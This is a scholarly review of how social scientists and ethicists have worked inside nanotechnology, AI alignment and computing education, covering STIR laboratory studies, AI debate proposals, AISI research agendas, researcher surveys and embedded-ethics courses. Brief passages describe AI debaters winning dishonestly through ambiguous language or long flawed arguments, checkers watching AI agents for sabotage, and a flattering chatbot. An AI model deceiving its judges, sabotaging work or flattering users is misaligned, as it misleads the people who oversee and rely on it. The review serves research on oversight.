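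Social scientists in Britain had similar trouble with the roles that scientists and funders gave them. In *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (2015), Balmer, Calvert and colleagues pooled their experiences of working with synthetic biologists and engineers. Some roles were narrow. A social scientist might have to stand in for the public, or act as a "foreteller" who predicts what could go wrong so that a project can satisfy its funder. Some social scientists were expected to be "yes men". The researchers wanted to help produce the knowledge, and found that they had to move between roles, sometimes working as colleagues and sometimes as outside critics.

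A year later the same group published advice based on more than 48 researcher-years of such work. Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016), in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, recommend the following:

- Experiment together. Scientists should commit themselves to changing how they work before a funder awards the grant, and social scientists should often refuse last-minute invitations.
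- Take risks, including with how social scientists present their findings. Universities and funders should protect junior researchers, who risk most because academic careers reward work within a single discipline.
- Reflect on the collaboration jointly, including on whose contributions count.
- Discuss goals that the partners do not share. Some scholars advise a degree of concealment, but Balmer and colleagues found that hidden aims become unbearable in long projects.
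- Be neighbourly, which means staying close and treating conflict as part of the work.

Social scientists can follow some of this advice by themselves, but much of it depends on funders, universities and senior scientists. The group acknowledges this, noting that social scientists often have to empathise with people in power who need not empathise in return. The group based its rules on long experience and did not compare projects that followed them with projects that did not. *We have never been ELSI researchers* disputes that researchers needed to shift away from ELSI.

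### Questions that changed laboratory decisions

Erik Fisher's laboratory studies produced more encouraging results. As a doctoral student at the University of Colorado, Fisher spent 33 months with engineers in a nanotechnology laboratory. He then led Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project based at Arizona State University in which ten doctoral students each studied two laboratories. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), the project's annual report, describes the results.

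Fisher calls the approach midstream modulation. Scientists make many small choices during their research, and an embedded researcher tries to make those choices visible. This can take time, because scientists often deny making any. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told a STIR researcher. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a recent study using the same method, divides the process into three stages. At first, assumptions about society or ethics influence the work without the scientist noticing. The scientist then becomes aware of them, and may finally change the work deliberately.

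The main tool is a sheet of paper with four boxes, which the embedded researcher and the scientist repeatedly fill in together. Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who took part in STIR, explains it in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). An "opportunity" is a situation that requires a decision, "considerations" are whatever is relevant to that decision, "alternatives" are the available actions, and the "outcome" is what the scientist chooses.

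Stavrianakis also retells the example that Fisher used to train the group. A doctoral student was running an experiment designed by the laboratory director, who had specified a single material. The design apparently left the student nothing to decide, but the student told Fisher that the material was "messy". Fisher took the remark as an opportunity, and over several weeks the two discussed why the material was inadequate, what else mattered in choosing one, and what could replace it. They found an alternative that was better for both the experiment and the environment. The laboratory changed its set-up and began a new line of research with the new material.

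The change helped both the environment and the experiment, so we cannot tell from this example what the student would have done if the two had conflicted. A case from STIR comes closer to that test, because the questions changed what an engineer did without making the research any faster or better. Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, discussed with environmental engineers how they disposed of nanomaterials. One of them called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the public's possible concerns. Soon afterwards the same engineer stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous, but the group could not decide. The engineer still came to think that such discussions were worthwhile, because they could expose gaps in policy that nobody would notice from outside a laboratory.

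Other reported changes were smaller or harder to attribute. Several biologists started wearing their lab coats again after a STIR researcher questioned their safety practices. A scientist testing whether nanoparticles from dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet cycle to the dry cycle, an option that had come up in an earlier session with the four boxes. But the wet-cycle tests had found nothing, which was reason enough to switch. Looking back after a year and a half, one laboratory director found that only some changes had lasted, and thought they were the ones connected to a student's own research interests.

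Fisher designed the method, led the project and co-wrote the report on its success. The report describes changes to research decisions as occasional and does not compare the laboratories with similar ones that had no embedded researcher. Still, the disposal case is specific enough to count against the claim that such researchers never affect technical practice.

Stavrianakis has a different objection, which would hold even if every reported change were real. Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, so the method started from the scientists' existing concerns. It could help them take more into account as they pursued their own goals, but it left no room for questions an anthropologist might bring. Stavrianakis considers a collaboration worthwhile when it enables both sides to name a problem, or do something, that neither could before. A biologist in Basel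 said, "I don't need any justification," cutting short one attempt to discuss the purpose of research.

The change of material belongs to the service mode if we classify it by who framed the problem, because Fisher and the student improved an experiment whose purpose the director had already set. People in a service role can therefore influence technical decisions, at least when a better decision also serves the goal someone else has chosen.

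### Why some researchers had more influence than others

The researchers in Fisher's studies mostly raised matters that the scientist they were working with could act on, such as which material to use or how to dispose of it. They returned regularly with a fixed set of questions while the decision was still open. Viseu's proposal about the videos was no more ambitious, but she made it once, alone, to a group that had already agreed on what its users were like. Rabinow and Bennett asked for much more, since they wanted the scientists to change how they worked with other fields.

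The source of funding may also affect how much influence such scholars have. A separate grant to Arizona State University supported the STIR students, so the laboratories they visited did not control their pay. Viseu was on the payroll of the facility she studied, and Rabinow and Bennett depended entirely on SynBERC. But the genome project also paid the ELSI scholars, and they helped to change laws. They had their influence outside the laboratory, where the project's leaders had less reason to resist it.

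These features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell from a handful of cases which of them affected the outcome. The standards of success also varied. Fisher counted a changed decision as a success. Viseu and Stavrianakis wanted new questions and a new kind of collaboration, and by that measure Stavrianakis found STIR itself disappointing. Some of the disagreement between the hopeful and the bitter accounts therefore comes from their different standards.

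Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Such accounts are useful for showing how something can happen, such as how a database can come to stand for a social scientist's whole contribution, but they are much weaker evidence of other people's motives. Viseu concedes that the director may have disliked the readings for ordinary teaching reasons. Personal accounts also cannot show how common an experience is. Many other researchers, mostly women, told Viseu similar stories after her talks, but people with happier experiences had less reason to approach her. She also reports, though, that embedded researchers seldom publish their failures, so the published record may look better than the reality. The STIR studies used one method in twenty laboratories, which makes them easier to compare, but the researchers who ran them had a stake in the result.

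An outsider could check who defined a social scientist's job, and when, from contracts, grant proposals and meeting minutes, but these can be hard to get. Shortly before leaving Cornell, Viseu asked for a copy of the proposal that had created her post, and both the facility and the responsible official at the National Science Foundation refused.

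## Social science in the service of alignment research

American nanotechnology policy called for research on societal concerns without specifying its form, but alignment researchers made a more specific request. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) called for experiments on whether people judge arguments well enough for a particular method of training AI systems to work. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published the paper in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. It is a clear early case of the service mode in alignment research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still draws on it for part of its research agenda.

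### Debate with people in place of machines

Irving and Askell started from the premise that nobody can write down precise rules for what people value, so developers must instead ask people many questions about which actions are better or worse, and train AI systems on the answers. But people often answer such questions badly because they have prejudices, lack expertise, or cannot think through something as large as the design of a city's transport. Irving and Askell therefore wanted AI systems to aim for the answer a person would give with full information, unlimited time and no bias. They call this ideal "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy.

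Debate is a training method for approximating that ideal. Two AI systems give rival answers to a question and take turns arguing. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Even a judge who knew nothing about passport services can now make a sensible choice. Irving and Askell hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy between skilled debaters, because a liar could not answer an honest opponent's points.

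How well debate works depends heavily on the judge. Judges who drop a prejudice when a debater points it out will reach better answers than they could alone, but those who like to hear the prejudice confirmed will reward the AI systems for confirming it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves judgement above some threshold of ability and worsens it below, but they did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

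In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters, with one arguing for the truth, another for a falsehood, and a third person judging. Researchers could then study human judgement without waiting for better machines, and the social scientists who ran the experiments would need no background in machine learning.

Irving and Askell's own informal trials showed why they wanted help from social scientists. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the rectangles that the debaters drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel revealed by each. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would stumble where an AI system might not. In another trial,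 experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. For a later debate on a different question, Irving and Askell let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. These were demonstrations with a few colleagues, and Irving and Askell did not offer them as data.

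They wanted social scientists to design proper experiments on questions such as these:

- How well do untrained people judge debates, and does training help?
- Can researchers pick out good judges, and do people who judge well in one subject judge well in others?
- Which kinds of question do people answer most reliably?
- Which rules of debate make judging easier?
- Do groups judge better than individuals?

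Irving and Askell took the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as one model. Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training still improved people's forecasts a year or more later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They also suggested adapting a study of discrimination in which economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs and varied only whether the name sounded white or African American. In the adapted version, judges would hear a debate about whether to call an applicant back. They might see an argument that relied on the name as plainly racist, or they might be persuaded by it.

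### What the engineers had already decided

Irving and Askell divide alignment into three problems: defining human values satisfactorily, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. They leave the algorithms to machine learning researchers and say their paper is about the other two problems, but almost all the experiments they describe are about gathering data. They had already adopted a working definition of values, chosen to learn values by asking people questions, and picked debate as the method to examine. They had also chosen to study one person's values instead of a group's, because they thought a single person was hard enough. An experiment would count as a success for debate if the winner was the debater defending an answer the experimenters already knew to be true.

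Each of these choices is defensible, and an experiment without a known answer could not have measured anyone's accuracy. But the choices leave little room for a social scientist who would have framed the problem differently. A political theorist might think that alignment becomes difficult only when people disagree, and that studying one person at a time therefore removes the problem. Irving and Askell list experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, neuroscience and law as relevant fields. They do not mention sociology, anthropology or STS, whose researchers would be more likely to ask who is training the system and for whom.

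Irving and Askell describe their goal as "engineering rather than science". A psychologist usually wants to know how people behave in ordinary life, whereas an alignment researcher can train the judges, or drop those who give poor answers if this does not bias the results too much. When the experimenters know the right answer, a poor judge is one who gets it wrong. On a question about values, the apparently technical step of screening the judges reopens the problem of definition, because the researchers must first decide what counts as poor judgement, and in doing so they partly decide what the AI system will learn to value.

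The four questions set out earlier place the proposal mostly in the service mode, because engineers framed the problem, but it was a generous form of service. Irving and Askell admitted that they lacked the experience outside machine learning to specify all the experiments they needed, and they had consulted many social scientists, including at a workshop at Stanford. They also said that a negative result would be valuable, since it would give researchers time to switch to another method or to press for policies that slow dangerous development. A psychologist's finding could therefore have ended work on debate, although the engineers would have decided whether to act on it.

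### Zero to two jobs a year

On the day the paper came out, OpenAI announced in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that it would hire social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Three years later Vael Gates, a cognitive scientist, described how the job market had turned out in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022). The post appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can and often work on risks from AI.

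Gates fitted the 2019 description closely, with a doctorate in computational cognitive science, experience with experiments involving thousands of participants, and collaborators in computer science. Gates estimated that AI safety offered perhaps zero to two such jobs a year, for leading quantitative researchers who could also program, and warned that an economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not find one. Many readers had taken the paper's title to mean that AI safety needed social scientists of every kind and level. An applicant for a DeepMind post helping with human experiments told Gates that the early stages covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

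The estimate came with a question mark and was based on one person's search for work. Commenters on the post were more hopeful. One thought the field could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over thirty years. Another, trained in computing and law, had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and found the sociologists on the team "massively useful". But that work concerned law and regulation, so it does not contradict Gates's claim that few social scientists had a place in the technical research.

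Gates's favourite objection to the post was that it confused the number of funded jobs with the amount of work that needed doing. The objection applies to the service mode generally, because when engineers decide what their project lacks, a real need will not lead to a job unless they recognise it. A count of vacancies in 2022 therefore measures what AI organisations thought they needed and could pay for.

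Gates also had a more personal reason for looking elsewhere. Running experiments in which people imitate AI systems sounded "not fun", because Gates had been drawn to psychology to learn how humans work, and these experiments would not explain that. A service role can therefore fail to attract good people, even when it is well paid and useful, if they don't find the host field's questions interesting.

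### What institutes, funders and companies want now

AISI now makes the most detailed requests. Irving has co-written several of the institute's papers, and its research agenda for cognitive scientists, *Cognitive Science*, credits the 2019 paper with inspiring its first set of problems. These concern the people who rate AI systems' answers during training. AISI asks, for instance, whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters do better after discussing a case, and how long they should spend on it. It also asks when people ignore an AI assistant's advice and when they follow it slavishly.

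Other problems on the agenda concern people who check the work of AI agents for sabotage. Nearly everything they see will be harmless, so it is hard to stay alert for the rare exception. Psychologists know this difficulty from other jobs that involve long periods of watching. The checkers may also have to review code they did not write and do not know well, perhaps with AI tools that bring their own risks.

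AISI assumes for its first set of problems that each answer has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if the rater cannot see it. The assumption suits computer code, which either has a hidden flaw or does not. It works less well for a chatbot's reply to someone who has quarrelled with a friend, because well-informed people may disagree about whether the reply should comfort or challenge that person.

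AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. According to AISI, its backers include several governments and charities as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, the UK government announced the first grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They went to 60 projects in eight countries, which AISI chose from more than 800 applications in fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection. Five of the seven advisers listed on the project's website are computer scientists or AI safety researchers, and the other two are cognitive scientists.

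The institute's job advertisements list similar skills. AISI's *Research Assistant* describes a post on a team that studies how AI systems influence people, with work that includes randomised trials, statistical modelling and coding. *Research Engineer*, for an engineering post on the effects of AI on society, includes a specialisation in social science, economics or criminology among the desirable qualifications. Demand has probably grown since Gates counted the jobs, but the ideal candidate has changed little.

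AI companies have also begun to study their users. Bo and colleagues observe that, until very recently, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focused more on their models' capabilities and behavior than on how people used them. The newer work they cite includes studies of how AI affects people's skills and emotional well-being.

Some cognitive scientists want more say in shaping advanced AI systems. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that their field has so far had a "limited role" in this work. Two of the workshop's four questions fit the service mode well: how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and what human ratings measure. The other two go beyond it: what the target of alignment should be, given that people's values vary and change, and how talking to AI systems alters those values. The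 organisers also planned a panel on whether it makes sense to fit AI systems to people in one direction only, and whether developers should move away from AI agents altogether.

Staff of a government institute helped to organise the workshop, so an organisation that mostly asks social scientists for service can also let them contest the goal. But no developer has to respond when participants in a half-day workshop question that goal. The sociologist Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar called the technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). In *Field Theory* (2026), Nelson reverses the relation between the fields by treating AI as something for social scientists to theorise, investigate and use for their own purposes.

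### The case for service

The first argument for service is urgency. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that people already delegate consequential tasks to AI agents, which act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise easily. Human judgement enters at every stage of training, when people select data, compare answers, audit a finished system and oversee its work. The paper identifies five weaknesses in this supervision: people's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot check work beyond their expertise.

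AI companies increasingly use AI agents for alignment research, which makes these weaknesses more dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which people make systematic errors. The agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. A psychologist who could show which errors human reviewers miss would be most useful before companies rely on such assessments. Given this deadline, a long effort to build a common theory for sociology and computer science seems desirable but not essential.

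AISI researchers wrote both papers, and their institute funds the kind of work they recommend. The papers also present arguments rather than experiments. But it is hard to dispute that people supervise AI systems imperfectly, since users who tried the flattering chatbot of April 2025 before its release liked it.

A second argument is comparative advantage. An engineer could learn to run a good experiment on human judgement, and a psychologist could learn to train a model, but each would spend years acquiring skills the other already has. Inexperience shows in existing trials of how people work with AI, which one researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues called "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". In the accompanying survey, technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to study people as a much bigger obstacle than researchers from psychology and neighbouring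 fields did (an average of 1.9 against 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4). A division of labour would address that obstacle.

Service also produces results that people can check. After 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people, much as Irving and Askell had proposed. AISI recounts that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. To counter the ambiguity, the researchers added a form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier version of its opponent that has not heard the later arguments. In 2025 theorists proposed a new form of debate to address the problem of long arguments. AISI now wants researchers to test this new form on people too, and to check whether the benefit of cross-examination holds up in further trials.

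Experiments on people thus changed the design of an alignment method, which is more than many of the ethicists and social scientists attached to nanotechnology achieved. But this result supports studying people more than it supports hiring social scientists, because AISI credits the findings to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both came from technical AI safety research.

Bo and colleagues describe a case in which engineers left such tests until late. Researchers in explainable AI spent years on methods that show why a model gave a certain answer, assuming that explanations would help people work with the model. Later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a model and make worse decisions. A psychologist in a service role could have tested that assumption early, without any say over the field's goals.

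The service mode is least convincing where people's values conflict. Voudouris and colleagues list this conflict as a bottleneck in supervision, alongside short attention and lack of expertise. A cognitive scientist can measure how much raters disagree and whether an hour's discussion resolves the disagreement. If it doesn't, no experiment will determine whose view the AI system should follow. Calling the disagreement a bottleneck suggests that better methods would recover a correct signal behind it, and many political theorists would deny that such a signal exists.

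Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to persist even among ideally informed people, and thought an AI system could then choose an action that was reasonable on every view, or wait for people to deliberate further. This is sensible advice for a system about to do something catastrophic, but it helps less with a chatbot whose user wants to know now whether to apologise to a friend, since declining to answer also affects what the user does next.

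### Beyond laboratory experiments

Later in 2019, the sociologist Mona Sloane and the anthropologist Emanuel Moss objected to the kind of social science that engineers were choosing. In *AI's social sciences deficit*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that cites Irving and Askell's paper, they agreed that AI developers need social scientists. But they thought it "misguided to only frame social issues in quantitative ways", as things to measure in abstract laboratory situations or thought experiments. They wanted developers to also use qualitative research, such as long interviews and observing people in their ordinary surroundings. Sloane told NYU (2019) that socially just technology requires "the broadest possible notion of social science".

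NYU's summary of the comment adds that qualitative researchers acknowledge their own biases, whereas the usual quantitative approach leaves out both these biases and the people who develop AI. This is unfair as a generalization about quantitative research, since Irving and Askell spend several pages on how their experiments could mislead them. But their experiments would indeed have examined only the judges and debaters, not the engineers who chose what to debate.

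The failed debate between computer scientists supports Sloane and Moss in a way that Irving and Askell did not discuss. A count of correct verdicts would have recorded one layperson who believed the liar, perhaps as a sign that people are poor judges. The trial became informative when someone found out how the layperson had understood the question. With hundreds of judges, interviews could show whether people choose wrongly because a lie persuades them, because they misread the question, or because they are tired and paid by the item, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

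Sloane and Moss present no evidence that qualitative research has made any AI system safer, though that would be hard to do in a short comment. Such research is also slower to use. An engineer can use an error rate directly in a training decision, but interview transcripts need interpretation first, and two researchers may interpret them differently. Qualitative work is therefore most useful early, when a team doesn't yet know what to measure.

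A wider choice of methods would not by itself move a project out of the service mode. The comment's summary says that engineers need to "enlist" expertise from many disciplines. But if a company enlists an ethnographer to watch raters at work so that it can collect better data from them, the ethnographer serves the company as much as a psychologist with a questionnaire would. An experiment can also supply grounds for contesting a goal, as Cheng and colleagues' did when it found that people prefer the chatbot that flatters them. Sloane's goal of socially just technology differs from the goal of AI that does what people want, and this difference, more than the preference for interviews, could lead to contest.

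### What AI researchers think of studying people

Bo and colleagues define studies of people broadly, to include interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most of the 93 through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which attracts both technical and non-technical researchers. They found the rest through social media and by writing to researchers who had written prominent papers.

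The 93 respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (from fields such as psychology, human-computer interaction, and science and technology studies), 25 people who worked on governance and 10 who worked on philosophy and ethics. More than nine in ten worked in North America or Europe. Only seven worked in industry, so the survey provides little information about the companies that build the most capable systems.

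The gap between how much researchers value studies of people and how often they do them held for quantitative and qualitative work, laboratory and field studies, experiments and observation, and broad and specialised samples. The size of the gap means little, because Bo and colleagues subtracted answers on a scale from "never" to "always" from answers on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Some gap is also to be expected, since it is easier to approve of a method than to find time to use it. But the direction was consistent, and respondents rated lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles, with no significant difference between disciplines.

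The survey found no general preference for quantitative over qualitative methods, which is some evidence against Sloane and Moss's 2019 account. The only significant preference was for field studies over laboratory studies. That fits poorly with the 2019 proposal to stage debates between volunteers, since such debates are laboratory studies.

Technical researchers nonetheless valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers did. Bo and colleagues described four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, human extinction, and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. For each risk, respondents rated the usefulness of several methods. Some methods involved people, such as tracking employees' programming skills over several years, and others, such as an automated benchmark, did not. Bo and colleagues then modelled the difference between the ratings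 for the two kinds of method.

For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers favoured human methods by an estimated 0.74 and technical researchers by 0.42, a difference of 0.32 (β = −0.32, p = 0.017). The preference was also 0.33 weaker for future risks. By these estimates, technical researchers had almost no preference either way on human extinction, the kind of risk that led many of them into the field. They may have thought that nobody can run an experiment on an event that has not happened. Irving and Askell had proposed avoiding this problem by studying now the human judgements on which the safety of future systems will depend.

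The survey found that technical researchers collaborate less often with other fields. It measured attitudes to methods and how often people work together, but did not record who chose the research question or who could stop a project, so its results cannot distinguish service from integration. For example, a technical researcher who always works with psychologists would give the same answer whether they treat the psychologists as equal partners or send them data to label.

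Interviewees gave some of the reasons for these attitudes. Several concerned quality and practicality. Developers update models so often that a study of one version may be out of date before it is published. Others had more to do with training and status. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers. Another, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose supervisor was interested only in benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. In the survey, worries about careers and publication ranked low on average, so these problems may be severe for a few people rather than common.

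The interviewees had volunteered, and most had some experience of research on people, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research, infer that the divide between disciplines is wider than their survey found. That is plausible, but their survey cannot establish it because it missed the sceptics.

Bo and colleagues recommend more research on people but warn against "human-washing", their term for including human participants superficially so that a study looks valid. If conferences began to require human participants, a team might pay fifty online workers to rate a chatbot's trustworthiness, leave the word undefined, and present the average rating as evidence of safety. The term echoes "ethics washing", but human-washing doesn't require an intention to mislead, and the researchers may believe their own result. Irving and Askell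 had a similar worry in 2019, that if the people playing dishonest debaters lied badly, the honest side would win and debate would appear safe when it was not.

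## Embedded ethics in courses and development teams

The term "embedded ethics" covers two practices. In courses, philosophers teach short units on ethics inside ordinary computing classes. In development teams, ethicists or social scientists join a project's meetings and study its ethical problems as they arise. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, note that some researchers also use the term for programming ethical principles directly into algorithms, which is a separate subject.

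Showing that embedded ethics works takes different evidence in courses than in development teams. A course succeeds if its graduates act differently, perhaps years later in a company their teachers never see. When an ethicist joins a team, the test is whether the team builds a better system, so researchers can look for changed decisions, as Erik Fisher did in his laboratory studies.

### How Harvard builds an ethics module

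The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme in 2017. It grew out of two elective courses that combined ethics with computing. Grosz and colleagues (2019) recall in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it when absorbed in a design task. They therefore decided to put ethics into many ordinary computing courses, so students would get used to thinking about it during technical work.

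A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in philosophy teaches each module, usually over one or two class meetings, and designs an assignment for it. The philosopher and the course's computer science professor agree on a topic, ideally before the semester begins, so that the philosopher has time to learn the technical material. The professor typically contributes only about three hours, but Grosz and colleagues consider this involvement crucial. In their experience, students see ethics as part of the course when the professor attends the session and the assignment counts towards the grade.

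In one module, for an introductory machine learning course, the philosopher first explained two kinds of theory about wrongful discrimination. According to anti-classification theories, an employer does wrong by treating applicants differently because of their race. According to anti-subordination theories, the employer does wrong by keeping a disadvantaged group in a subordinate position, which even a rule that never mentions race can do. The students applied both to an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with race because of past injustice.

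They then discussed COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and informs parole decisions. Mathematicians have shown that such a risk score generally cannot satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness at once. For the assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm and defended their choices. The module makes a good case for teaching the two subjects together, because a student can calculate how well an algorithm meets each definition of fairness but needs an argument to choose between them.

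The pilot ran in 14 courses from spring 2017 to spring 2018. In surveys after the sessions, more than 80% of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% said they wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme has since grown to about 24 courses a year and has employed as many as four philosophy postdocs at once. In one recent module, students discussed how to design self-driving cars for unavoidable collisions, after a car in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. The programme's director, Matthew Kopec, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025) that computer science professors now ask for more modules than the programme can teach.

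Grosz and colleagues did not treat the ratings as proof that the programme works. They hypothesised that repeated modules form a habit of ethical thinking, and wanted to test this by following students through their degrees and into their careers. They thought surveys before and after a single course would be of little use because each module is so small.

### Surveys at Northeastern and Toronto

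Researchers at two other universities ran such surveys anyway. Northeastern University's modules teach "values analysis", in which students work out whom a technology affects and which of those people's values may conflict. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, studied modules in five courses in autumn 2021, before Kopec moved to Harvard. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Of the 416 students enrolled, 189 supplied a usable pair of surveys, one from before the module and one from after it. Students rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, and the averages moved as follows:

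| Statement (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was confident I only wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

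All four attitudes moved in the direction the teachers wanted. But the last statement concerns the students' past, which no module could change, and agreement with it rose about as much as agreement with the second and fourth statements. Once Kopec and colleagues allowed for this drift, only the changes on the first and third statements remained statistically significant. Some statements also left little room for improvement, since 64% of students had already given the strongest answer on moral implications before the module.

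Students' answers changed most on whether technology design involves values, by about a third of a point. The modules teach this claim, so the result shows that some students accepted what they had heard, but not that they would reason better about an unfamiliar case. The study also had no control group, so other events during the semester could have contributed.

Students were more enthusiastic when asked about the modules directly. On average, they agreed that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). Because they tended to disagree that it had improved their programming (2.58), Kopec and colleagues concluded that students were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This check would detect students who agreed with everything, but not those who were just being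 polite when they said an ethics module had taught them ethics.

A 2022 University of Toronto study by Diane Horton and colleagues, summarised in Somerset's *Notes on: ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, did have a comparison group. In one programming course, 217 students took two modules on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which they argued for the view of an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. Another 624 students in a different course had no ethics modules. Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42.

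Both groups started at about 28 points. By the end, the students with modules averaged 32.4 and the others 28.2, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. This is a much clearer result than Northeastern's. However, Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random. The course with the modules was meant for computer science majors, and 24% of its participants were women, compared with 38% in the other group. The scores are also based on students' ratings of their own interest and confidence.

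Grosz and colleagues had expected modules in many courses to have a "compounding effect". Horton's group tested repeated modules in 2023 and found that more is not necessarily better, according to the abstract in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches, adds that students' scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level after a new module, but that extra modules within one semester did not raise students' confidence further. On this evidence, repeated modules seem to restore earlier gains rather than add to them, although a scale of interest and confidence might miss a gradual gain in skill.

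The Toronto group's 2024 study comes closest to measuring conduct at work. Horton and colleagues asked whether students who had taken modules went on to learn more about ethics on their own, and whether the modules helped them recognise and handle ethical issues during work placements. They concluded that modules can have these effects but that the question needs more research. At least some of their evidence comes from students' own reports of how useful the modules were.

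*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) calls for modules in theoretical computer science but reports no known test of whether students in theory courses carry ethical reasoning into later technical courses. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) describes a survey in which students with any kind of ethics training scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = 0.30) and on techno-solutionism (β = 0.17), the belief that technology can fix social problems. These are correlations, and the survey did not separate embedded modules from full courses. Still, Northeastern's modules aim to weaken that belief, so a test of confidence alone could show improvement even if students had become more techno-solutionist.

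### From the classroom to the workplace

To act well at work, a former student must notice a problem, know what to do about it, and be in a position to do it. Course ratings and attitude surveys mainly provide evidence about the first. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering chatbot even though its expert testers had noticed that something was wrong with it. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's introductory programming course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates do not necessarily feel able to question a manager's requests. He hopes that students who think about such situations in advance will be better prepared. This is plausible, but ratings collected after a class cannot confirm it.

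*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), a student journalist's article in the *Harvard Crimson*, describes a programming course's module on responsibility. The philosopher asked whether Facebook was responsible for letting advertisers discriminate by race, and whether Amazon was responsible for hiring software that discriminated by sex. Lattman learned that an engineer could be responsible for harm, but not how to foresee it, or whether to refuse, protest or resign if a manager demanded a harmful algorithm.

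A member of Harvard's AI safety student group said that students usually knew the correct answer before the lecture began. Another student thought that many of the philosophers did not understand the technical material, and called the programme "almost just performative". But two students Lattman interviewed had enjoyed their sessions, and the computer scientist Salil Vadhan described homework in which students expressed ideas of fairness mathematically. Later that year, Wang's *Crimson* column *Beyond Embedding Ethics* (2023) quoted one student who skipped a module because its assignment did not count towards the grade, and another whose essay nobody had graded.

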